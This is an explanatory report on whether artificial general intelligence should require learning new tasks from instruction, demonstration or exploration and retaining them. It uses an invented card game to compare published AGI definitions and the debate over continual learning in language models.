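# Learning new tasks from instruction as a test of artificial general intelligence

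## What it means for a model to learn after training

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Researchers do not agree on a definition, but some definitions require that a system be able to acquire skills its developers did not train it for, for instance when a user teaches it something new. Judging whether a language model meets this requirement involves knowing what happens when someone teaches it and what it retains afterwards.

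### Weights, inference time and context

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them using a very large body of text until the predictions become good. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. After this main training, developers usually run smaller rounds to make the model behave as they want.

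A model's weights normally stay fixed at inference time, the period when people use the trained model. Transformer's early 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights.

A model with fixed weights can still behave differently, because its output also depends on the context, which is the text and other input it has when it answers. Given weights θ and context c, the model computes p(next token | c, θ), the probability of each possible next token. Training changes θ, while a user changes c by typing a question, pasting in a manual or correcting a mistake. When a model does a task better because of something in c, with θ unchanged, researchers call it in-context learning, though they dispute whether it is really learning.

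The context window is the maximum length of a model's context. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, so a user could teach it only what fitted in that space. By early 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer, which puts two million at about 25 novels. A current model can therefore take in a whole textbook.

### One card game, three ways to teach it

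Suppose somebody invents a card game called Corvo this morning. Two players hold five cards each. In each round, the dealer turns up one card, and each player lays down one of their own. If the turned-up card is black, the higher of the players' cards scores a point, and if it is red, the lower one does. A seven loses to any other card, whatever the colour, and equal cards score nothing.

Learning from explanation means learning a task from a description of its rules or method. Here the user types the rules of Corvo into the context and asks the model to play. The model doesn't have to guess the rules, but it has never seen them applied and has to work out its moves from the written description.

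Learning from demonstration means acquiring the task from worked examples, with no statement of the rule. The user might show these rounds:

| Turned-up card | Player A | Player B | Point goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of clubs | 10 | 4 | A |
| 3 of hearts | 10 | 4 | B |
| Queen of spades | 7 | 2 | B |

A model that sees only these rounds cannot yet know the game's rules. The second round fits the real rule, but it also fits "hearts reverse the order" and "a turned-up card below five reverses the order". The third might show a rule about sevens or one about queens. More well-chosen rounds would rule out the wrong guesses.

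A model learning from exploration works out the task by acting and observing the results, without being given rules or examples. In Corvo, it would be told only that it may lay down a card and that a score appears after each round. It would then have to choose moves partly for the information they provide. For example, it would have to play a seven to find out how sevens work, and would probably lose the point. This doesn't require the weights to change, since the moves and scores can accumulate in the context.

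Real teaching usually mixes descriptions and examples. Brown and colleagues observe that a description plus a single example is close to how people pass on some tasks, such as paid piecework on the web. They also point out that a description alone can fall short. Someone told to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may not know which columns to include without seeing a sample table. But if a model receives both the rules of Corvo and twenty sample rounds and then plays well, a tester cannot tell whether it could have learned from the rules alone.

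### Where the lesson is kept, and for how long

How somebody teaches a system a task, where the system stores the resulting change, and how long that change lasts are separate questions. Arguments about whether language models "can learn" often conflate them. One side points to a model that has just picked up a game from its rules, the other points out that the model's weights have not changed, and both are right. The research literature has a similar problem. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) finds that existing classifications often confuse where an experience is stored with what form it takes and how the system manages it.

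For present purposes there are three places to keep Corvo.

| Place | What changes | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text before the model | The conversation closes, or the text outgrows the window |
| Stored notes | A file or database outside the model | Someone deletes the note, or the software fails to fetch it |
| Weights | The model itself | Later training overwrites it |

Learning through the context is the quickest method and the most fragile. A user who explains Corvo can play it with the model a minute later, but if she opens a new conversation, the model no longer has her explanation. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a model's unfinished plans and open files also disappear when the context window resets, unless something saves them outside the prompt. Coding systems such as OpenHands therefore keep drafts and the state of the terminal in a workspace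 and resume from there.

The software that does this saving is part of the harness, the program around a model that manages its context, tools and memory. A harness can store a line such as "Corvo: red reverses the order, sevens lose" and put it back into the context a week later. Anthropic's chatbot Claude remembers its users this way, using a separate database it can consult. Transformer compares Claude to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

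*Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark paper, puts the difference in symbols. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes s for the state that the harness has saved and e for a new experience, and describes learning as an update that takes θ, s and e and returns new values of θ and s. For a model with fixed weights the update becomes

(θ, s, e) → (θ, s′).

Only the notes change, but the paper still counts this as continual learning, meaning improvement over a sequence of tasks while keeping what was learned earlier. Older research on neural networks used the term for changes to the model's parameters, θ.

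*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that a note is not as good as a changed weight. The paper grants that a rule in a note can carry over to new cases when the harness retrieves it, but the skill then depends on that retrieval, and the context window limits how much the model can use at once. It argues that durable rules that should hold in any context belong in weights or some other part of the system that itself adapts. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how stale and low-quality notes also build up over time until they dominate search results, so a system that relies on notes has to discard them as well as write them. A note may be enough for a game with three rules, but the objection to notes gets stronger as the skill gets larger and harder to put in words.

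To get Corvo into the model's weights, a developer has to train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. In 2020 Brown and colleagues wrote that this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each task. What the model learns is then available in every later conversation, even with nothing about Corvo in the context. Fine-tuning can also damage what the model knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Google lets business customers do this to its Gemini models. According to Transformer, LoRA is good for small updates but unsuited to large changes of skill.

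Models have fixed weights at inference time because companies build and run them that way, but some experiments depart from this. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a workspace with the training tools switched off. The model's best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. Part of the improvement may have come from fixing a fault: in one published case the original model wrote the same sentence 549 times and never reached an answer. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that only three of eight reported sessions ended in a submitted edit, and that every session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.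 The newspaper's reporters found no independent replication. The experiment shows that a model can change its own weights without training, but nobody taught it a new task, and the result is still far from learning Corvo and retaining it.

The method of teaching also does not determine where the learning is stored. A developer can fine-tune a model on the rulebook, on recorded rounds or on the model's own trial games, and a harness can store any of the three as notes. So "the model learned Corvo" is an incomplete report unless it includes where the learning is stored and how long it lasts.

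In this report, retention means still having a learned skill or fact after the session in which it was taught. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also separates learning from retention. It defines learning as acquiring knowledge or skills "through experience, study, or instruction" and treats memory as a separate ability to maintain them over time. A system that plays Corvo well at ten in the morning but can no longer do so by the afternoon has, in the paper's terms, a failure of memory. The paper adds that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and that they would also need to retain what they learn to behave robustly.

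### Where the idea came from

The wish for a machine that can learn things nobody built into it is as old as the term AGI. Burnell and colleagues, who include the DeepMind researcher Shane Legg, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, whose definition included the power to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". Legg coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book Ben Goertzel was preparing. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter written for that book and published online early, Voss (2002) described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything".

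In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) gave what they called a loose description of AGI. They described systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that were unknown to them when they were created. They contrasted these with "narrow AI", programs for a specific task such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. They also preferred "AGI" to "human-level intelligence" because human ability is so uneven across tasks that they doubted anyone could define a human level for a machine with a different design. They did not propose a test in the preface or specify how such a system would learn or where it would store what it learned.

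For language models the question became practical with GPT-3. Until then, the normal way to get a model to do a new task was to fine-tune it. Brown and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and put the task into the context, under three conditions: an instruction only ("zero-shot"), one example ("one-shot"), or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). They credit the approach to OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-2, where it had given poor results. With the larger GPT-3 it often worked. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The examples in that test mostly showed the model that the answer should be exactly one word, and the prompts with examples also used a fill-in-the-blank layout that the zero-shot prompts lacked.

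Another of their trials is closer to Corvo. The researchers invented words, defined each one once and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. When told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, the model wrote about owning one that an uncle had given. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it produced "screeghed at each other", which is awkward but makes sense. The model completed five such sentences and nobody scored them, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the researchers' terms for in-context learning, presenting it under the same three headings.

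GPT-3 often performed much worse with an instruction alone than with examples, and the next step was to train models to follow instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) called their method instruction tuning. They took 62 datasets, wrote instructions for each in about ten different wordings, and fine-tuned a model of 137 billion weights on the mixture. To test the model on unfamiliar kinds of task, they sorted the datasets into twelve types and left the type being tested out of the tuning. A model tested on translation, for example, was tuned only on other types of task. When neither model was given examples, the tuned model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

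When Wei and colleagues tuned a model on the same tasks without the instructions, or with only the dataset's name in their place, it did substantially worse on the held-out tasks. Tuning with the instructions made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the practice tasks may have used up a small model's whole capacity.

OpenAI extended the idea from research datasets to requests by its own customers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, then trained it further towards the answers that contractors ranked higher. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the original had examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version with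 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed some instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that it had generalised the notion of following instructions. But the contractors were judging help with ordinary requests. Nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and almost all the rest asked for answers, ideas, conversation, summaries or similar help. A person who types in the rules of Corvo today relies on this kind of training, in which developers changed the weights so that the model would make better use of descriptions in its context.

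## What definitions of AGI say about learning

Some definitions of AGI leave learning out. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could in principle meet this definition using only skills that its developers had trained into it beforehand. Murray Shanahan's 2015 book, *The Technological Singularity*, describes an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes both in a survey of nine definitions. Anyone testing a system against a definition like Shanahan's also needs to know how a teacher may present the new task and whether the system must keep the skill afterwards. Definitions differ on both points, and several leave at least one open.

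### Learning as the whole measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gets from given prior knowledge and experience. He argued that skill at a task known in advance is poor evidence of intelligence, since developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited data.

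Chollet separates the learner from its product. During training, the learner meets situations from a task, responds to them and receives feedback. It then outputs what he calls a skill program, a frozen version of its ability at that task, and the tester scores only this program on new situations. With some subscripts left out, the learner's intelligence is

average over tasks of [ v × q × Σ p × G / (P + E) ].

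The average covers the scope, which is the range of tasks the tester has chosen to count. For each task, q is the skill level that is good enough and v is the value of reaching it. The sum runs over the possible curricula, or courses of training, that bring the learner to that level, and p is the probability of each one. A learner that succeeds only half the time therefore loses about half the credit.

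The remaining three terms are based on the lengths of computer programs. S is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and H(S) is its length. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when x is already available.

- Priors: P = [H(S) − H(S | start)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the learner's initial state already supplies.
- Experience: E = Σ [H(S | state) − H(S | state, data)] / H(S), summed over the steps of training. Each step adds the relevant information that the new data offers and the learner does not yet have.
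- Generalization difficulty: G = H(S | practice, start) / H(S), where "practice" is the shortest program that would have scored best on the training situations. G is the share of the solution still missing when that program and the learner's initial state are both available.

Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive of these. Chollet illustrates it with labelled points on a line. If the point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true, one of the shortest rules that fit is "true above zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored the old points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labelled it correctly. A task has high generalization difficulty when the simplest rule that fits the practice examples fails on new ones in this way.

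Corvo, the card game invented earlier, can serve as a simple example with made-up numbers. Suppose the shortest program that plays it well is 100 bits long. Systems A and B both start with 40 of those bits, because they already know about cards and scoring, so P is 0.4 for each. A plays well after seeing three recorded games, each containing 20 bits it lacked, for a total of 60, so E is 0.6. B reaches the same skill after 3,000 games. It learns very little from each, so most of what the next game shows is still new to it. If the average game contains 15 bits that B lacks, the total is 45,000 and E is 450. For simplicity, let G be 0.2 for both systems, let v and q be 1, and assume that both always succeed.

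| System | Training | P | E | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 games | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 3,000 games | 0.4 | 450 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| C | 3,000 games, nearly all repeats | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | None, as the rules are built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B play equally well, but A's score is about 450 times higher. The score does not depend only on the number of examples, though. C also sees 3,000 games, but 2,997 of them are copies of the three that A saw. C learned all it needed from the first three, and repeats that contain nothing new for a learner do not lower its score. D plays perfectly from the start and scores zero because it had nothing left to learn. A tester who counted only examples would rank D first and give B and C the same rank.

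Chollet notes that a curriculum can model teaching as well as a learner's own exploration, so in principle the formula covers a pupil who reads a rulebook. Suppose A had read the rules of Corvo instead of watching games. The rulebook supplies the same 60 bits, so P + E is still 1. Since A made no scored moves in training, the "practice" program is trivial and contributes nothing, which raises G to 0.6. A's score triples, which is odd because A no longer had to infer the rules. The formula therefore measures learning from examples and feedback better than it measures learning from explanation.

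To compare machines and people fairly, Chollet recommends tasks that draw only on knowledge people are born with, such as the idea that objects persist or a sense of small numbers. The tasks should not use language or learned symbols, which excludes written instructions. He also recommends that the tester fix one skill level that both sides can reach and compare how much experience each needs to reach it, because comparing their best scores would measure skill instead.

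To apply the measure to a language model, a tester has to decide what the learner is. If it is the training process, the finished model is only a skill program, and the measure does not apply to it. If the learner is the model together with its context, everything relevant that the model learned in training counts as priors. A model trained on thousands of card-game rulebooks would start Corvo with a higher P than a person who has never played cards. H also cannot, in general, be computed exactly, so any real test can only approximate the formula. Chollet presents the measure mainly as a change of perspective and does not claim that it is the one true definition.

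Chollet's measure does not account for retention. For simplicity, he assumes that the learner starts each new task with only its built-in priors, so a system that learned Corvo in the morning and forgot it by the afternoon would score as well as one that remembered it. He says that one could extend the setup to lifelong learning.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also use learning as the only measure, but they want to drop the word "general". The group, which includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that people are specialists too. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess compared with other people but not compared with a computer. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans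 can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues call their definition most similar to Chollet's, though they reject his use of human performance as the standard. Measuring speed, as they do, can also reverse Chollet's ranking of two learners. Suppose A takes an hour to play its three games of Corvo, while B plays its 3,000 games against itself in a minute. A still scores higher on Chollet's formula because it needed fewer games, but B adapted faster. Goldfeder and colleagues approve of methods like B's, citing self-play and large-scale exploration in simulation as ways for machines to surpass people without imitating them. They also favour self-supervised learning, in which a system finds structure in unlabelled data.

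A tester would need more detail than the definition provides. It refers to adaptation time in some places and to efficiency under realistic resource constraints in others, without settling whether to measure hours, examples or computing power. It also leaves open which tasks are useful enough to count, and it has no condition about explanation or about keeping a skill after acquiring it.

### Learning within the prompt

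In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an executive and researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the leading chatbots of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They said these systems were general in five respects: the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the kinds of input and output they handled, the languages they used, and their "instructability".

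"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, uses "instructability" to mean in-context learning, whether from examples or from a description alone. In one prompt without examples, they define "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as *give* and *take*, and ask for some. They consider in-context learning especially important for general AI because it lets a model go beyond tasks that appear in its training text to any task that somebody can describe. Earlier systems, they say, were limited to tasks their engineers had foreseen, even when trained on many of them.

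Of the definitions considered here, this one most clearly includes learning from explanation, but the essay's examples require little of it. Another example, writing a poem about cats in the style of Hemingway, requires the model to combine things it already knows about in a new way. Finding equiantonyms is closer to learning a new task, but the rule fits in one sentence. The essay reports no experiment on how well the models of the time learned from longer or less familiar explanations.

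Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that critics should not object to the design of a system that can pass a well-constructed test, and that if the test is too weak, critics should improve it. On that view, fixed weights alone do not count against a system. They do not discuss whether a system keeps what it learns, so a tester who cares about retention would have to add a delay to the test.

Morris and colleagues responded that generality must be paired with a measure of performance, since a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong has not mastered it. They placed the chatbots the essay praised at "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI in their scheme.

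### Learning on a list of abilities

That scheme has two scales. One measures performance, from "emerging" (about equal to an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the median of skilled adults) to "superhuman". The other separates narrow systems from general ones. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every use that people will find for it.

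"Levels of AGI" holds that a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it. A system that plays a newly taught game from its notes and one that plays it from changed weights would therefore count equally, provided both can play. For the same reason, the scheme does not favour any method of teaching. It also doesn't specify how long a skill must last.

Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks, "key prerequisites" for generality, but they leave open whether metacognitive tasks should be compulsory in testing. A system reaches a level by performing well enough on most cognitive tasks, so unless learning tasks are compulsory, it could fail all of them and still qualify on the rest. Morris and colleagues do suggest that testers keep adding new tasks to the benchmark, which would make it harder to pass on prepared skills alone.

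A later paper from Google DeepMind, which shares several authors with the levels scheme, makes learning a stricter requirement. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, reasoning, learning and memory. They argue that a system that lags behind humans in any of them clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. A system that cannot learn therefore falls short of that generality, however well it does in the other nine.

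Their definition of learning, as the last section mentioned, includes acquiring skills through "instruction". The more detailed list that follows has six kinds of learning:

| Kind of learning | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Concept formation | Picking out the key features of things to form categories and ideas |
| Associative learning | Learning which events or objects go together |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning from the rewards and punishments that follow an action |
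| Observational learning | Learning by watching others perform a task |
| Procedural learning | Learning a skill by practising it |
| Language learning | Learning vocabulary and syntax, including programming languages and ways of using software tools |

Someone learning Corvo could form an idea of what a strong card is, associate red cards with a reversed order, learn from lost points, watch other people play, or practise. None of the six headings is for learning a task from a description of its rules. Language learning comes closest, because people often learn a programming language from a manual, but it covers only languages and tools. Other faculties cover parts of the process, since perception includes reading comprehension and reasoning includes drawing conclusions from given rules. A tester could find both strong and still not know whether the system can learn to play an unfamiliar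 game well from its rulebook. So a test suite built from the six headings alone could miss learning from explanation, even though the definition above them includes it.

Few tests exist for the other kinds either. When they announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues named learning as one of five abilities with the largest gaps in evaluation and opened a competition to design tests for them.

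They say in a footnote that robust systems would need to keep what they learn, for example through a continuous learning process, but they set no minimum period for retention. They also treat memory as a separate faculty, which includes keeping track of the actions needed to perform a skill. Since a system must match people in every faculty, one that lost each new skill overnight would fail on memory even if it learned quickly.

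The framework does not specify where a system must store what it learns. Burnell and colleagues recommend that testers evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, so a harness that saves notes could help it pass. They warn that tools can also make a test invalid. If a system looks up a historical event on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) assigns retention a fixed number of points in its AGI score. It defines AGI as a system that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it adapts Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of intelligence testing, into ten broad abilities worth 10% each. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

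| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
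| Total | 27% | 57% |

The definition's main learning requirement is long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the capability to "continually learn new information". Its three parts are associative memory, worth 4%, memory for the gist of stories and events, worth 3%, and exact recall, worth 3%. The sample questions test what the system remembers after a delay. For example, it must summarise the ending of a novel draft from yesterday, or identify the main conflict in a film that the user showed it last weekend.

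One item under associative memory comes very close to testing whether a system can be taught a skill. The system has to learn a sequence of steps or rules, retain it, and carry it out when the user names the procedure. In the example, the user asks the system to format a balance sheet to match a new standard they discussed earlier that week. The system could have learned the standard from explanation, but it must still be able to apply it days later, so formatting the sheet correctly during the original discussion is not enough to pass.

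Learning within a session falls under on-the-spot reasoning. Induction, discovering the rule behind a set of cases, is worth 4%, and GPT-5 scored 2%. "Adaptation" is worth 1%, and GPT-5 scored 0%. Its example, a small case of learning from exploration, is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person uses feedback on each attempt to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards.

GPT-5's total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's, but none of the increase came from long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues write that both models lack "appreciable" ability there, so the models may have some ability that is too small to earn a point. The scores do not cover models released after GPT-5.

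Because the weights are equal, storing new information counts for as much as auditory processing. A system that could not store anything new but had perfect scores everywhere else would reach 90%, which is short of AGI but appears close to it. A reader who cares about teaching should therefore look at the storage score separately.

### The definitions compared

The table lists what each definition requires on its own terms. "Not specified" means that a tester would have to add the condition.

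| Definition | Does it require learning? | Which way of teaching? | Does retention count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Yes, learning is the whole measure | Any in the formula, but his advice on tests excludes language | No, the learner starts each task blank |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | It is one of five marks of generality | Explanation or demonstration in the prompt | Not specified |
| Morris and colleagues | They call it a prerequisite, but leave open whether tests of it are compulsory | Not specified | Not specified |
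| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, for the full 100% | Mainly material the user has told or shown the system, with a few points for induction and feedback | Yes, from earlier the same day to about a week in the examples |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes, as one of ten faculties | "Instruction" is in the definition, but explanation in general is not among the six kinds | Yes, through the memory faculty and a footnote, with no set period |
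| Goldfeder and colleagues | Yes, though they offer the measure as a replacement for AGI | Not specified, with a preference for self-supervised learning | Not specified |

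## Deciding whether AGI should require learning

Whether AGI should require learning is partly a question of how to use the term, which no experiment can settle. But the people who argue about it also make testable claims about what jobs demand and what language models can do. They also have different requirements in mind. A definition might require a system to learn new tasks in some way after training, to learn them from explanation, or to retain them. Most of the arguments support only one or two of these requirements.

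### Arguments for requiring learning

Chollet points out that developers can use training data to give a system skill at a known task. This implies that AGI should require learning, because if generality means coping with tasks that nobody prepared the system for, a tester has to use tasks that are new to it.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that AI companies have spent to give their models particular skills. The companies paid doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and example answers. Millidge compares this to expert systems, older programs that ran on rules taken from human specialists, and infers that current models still lack the core ability to learn that an AGI would need.

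Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes that trained skills stay narrow. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that his company trains models on many tasks to produce general ability, not to cover every skill. He compared this to the step from GPT-1, which learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other text, to GPT-2, which learned from a wide sample of the internet. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern with a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem.

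This example supports Chollet's argument more than it weakens it. Amodei shows that the model is general by pointing to something it learned from its context, so he also relies on performance at a task the model wasn't prepared for. Broad training may well produce an ability to learn, but testers still have to check for it. Chollet's argument therefore supports requiring learning in some form. It gives no reason to prefer explanation over worked examples, and a system could meet the requirement even if it forgot the task an hour later.

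In June 2025, Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten at these tasks. He argued that a human editor who started at that level would improve, but a model doesn't because users can't give it lasting high-level feedback.

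Patel compares users who keep refining a prompt to a teacher who gives saxophone lessons to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves after the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student would learn this way, however good the notes became.

In December Patel added the case of a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that this was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the next small task would need another round of training. Employers value human workers because they don't need a separate round of training for each small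 task.

Patel's argument applies to AGI only if AGI means being able to do people's jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he suggests defining it as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs. Someone who defines AGI differently can agree with him about editors and macrophages and still leave learning out of the definition.

Others question how much work depends on learning on the job. Replying to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks. No company offered this as an easy feature, though. He also thought models in mid-2025 failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused. Amodei told Patel that programmers seldom complain about Claude's lack of experience with their company's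 code, because the model can read the code into its context, whereas an engineer might need six months to get to know it. Patel responded that a codebase is an unusual kind of written memory, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have an equivalent.

Amodei may be right about coding and Patel about editing, because a model can read code, but nobody has written down everything an editor knows about what an audience likes. Some cases fall in between. After Patel rewrote the first few paragraphs of a model's essay and showed them to it, the model made good suggestions for the next paragraph, but by the end of the session it had lost that understanding. A harness could save the rewritten paragraphs and supply them next time, which might recover part of what the model had learned.

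Patel's argument from work mainly supports retention, since an editor who forgot Monday's corrections by Tuesday would never improve. It also somewhat supports learning from explanation, because feedback at work is often a sentence or two about what to do differently. If he is right about the saxophone, though, explanation alone is not enough for some skills.

Patel also points out that AI companies pay other firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The second claim assumes that AGI has to learn on the job, so Patel can't use the argument to prove that it does. The argument is better as one about timing, since the companies' spending suggests that they don't expect models to learn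 these skills on the job soon.

One reply is that training a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to one company. The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that a model learns on the job slowly or unreliably. In that case, preparing it beforehand would still be worthwhile, as school usually is for people who go on to learn well at work.

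Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He gave the example of a superintelligent 15-year-old who is a great student but doesn't know very much. If people are the standard example of general intelligence, and no one starts out with the skills for every job, then their generality must lie in their ability to learn. On this view, a system could qualify as an AGI while it was still a student, long before it was an expert in anything.

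People get their abilities by learning, but that does not show that a machine must get them the same way. Amodei places a model's training between human evolution and learning within a lifetime, and points out that a trained model already knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronics. Such a model is more like a graduate of every course than a 15-year-old. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine has to acquire its skills on the job, but a weaker answer to the claim that a model that can't learn anything further lacks something people have. Sutskever's argument supports requiring both learning and retention, because a student who forgot each lesson would never become an expert, but it does not specify how the machine should be taught.

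Developers can't train a model on tasks that won't exist until after its training ends, such as filling in next year's tax form or playing a newly invented game. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed make a broader argument in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations of the world. The two have founded a company to build agents that do this, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

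A critic could reply that most new tasks are only partly new. Next year's tax form will differ from this year's in a few places, and a model can read the instructions. But a model that reads new instructions and then fills in the form correctly has learned from explanation, so the critic is still relying on the model's ability to learn. The critic could also say that the developer will soon release an updated model, which may be good enough for tax forms but won't help with a rule that one office adopted on Tuesday. The argument from new tasks most directly supports requiring learning from explanation, because new forms, laws and programs usually come with written instructions. It supports requiring retention only for tasks that come up again.

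### Arguments against requiring it

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel's June essay in 2025 with *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He says that existing models are already AGI and that the lack of continual learning won't hold up progress. He thinks Patel wants machines to resemble people, when what matters is how capable they are. He compares AI engineers to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' invention into a 737. He also denies that AGI has to be able to step into a person's job.

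Others agree that broad training may be enough for most purposes. Amodei thinks that training and in-context learning together might produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he says he isn't sure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks that models would transform the world even if they stayed near their 2025 level and never gained continual learning. In May 2026, Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* similarly argued that in research, a mathematician might learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model could still have new insights in it.

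These are mostly claims about usefulness, and a system can be very useful without being general. Caring only about capability doesn't exclude learning either, because picking up a new game is a capability, and a tester can observe it without knowing how the system does it. Lambert himself expects language model systems to learn continually, though not in the way people do, and he notes how fast they already pick up subtle context. He also quotes Chollet asking Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly, since the two sounded the same to Chollet. So Lambert's argument counts against requiring a system to learn as people do, or to improve over months as Patel's editors did, but not against requiring it to be able to take on an unfamiliar task.

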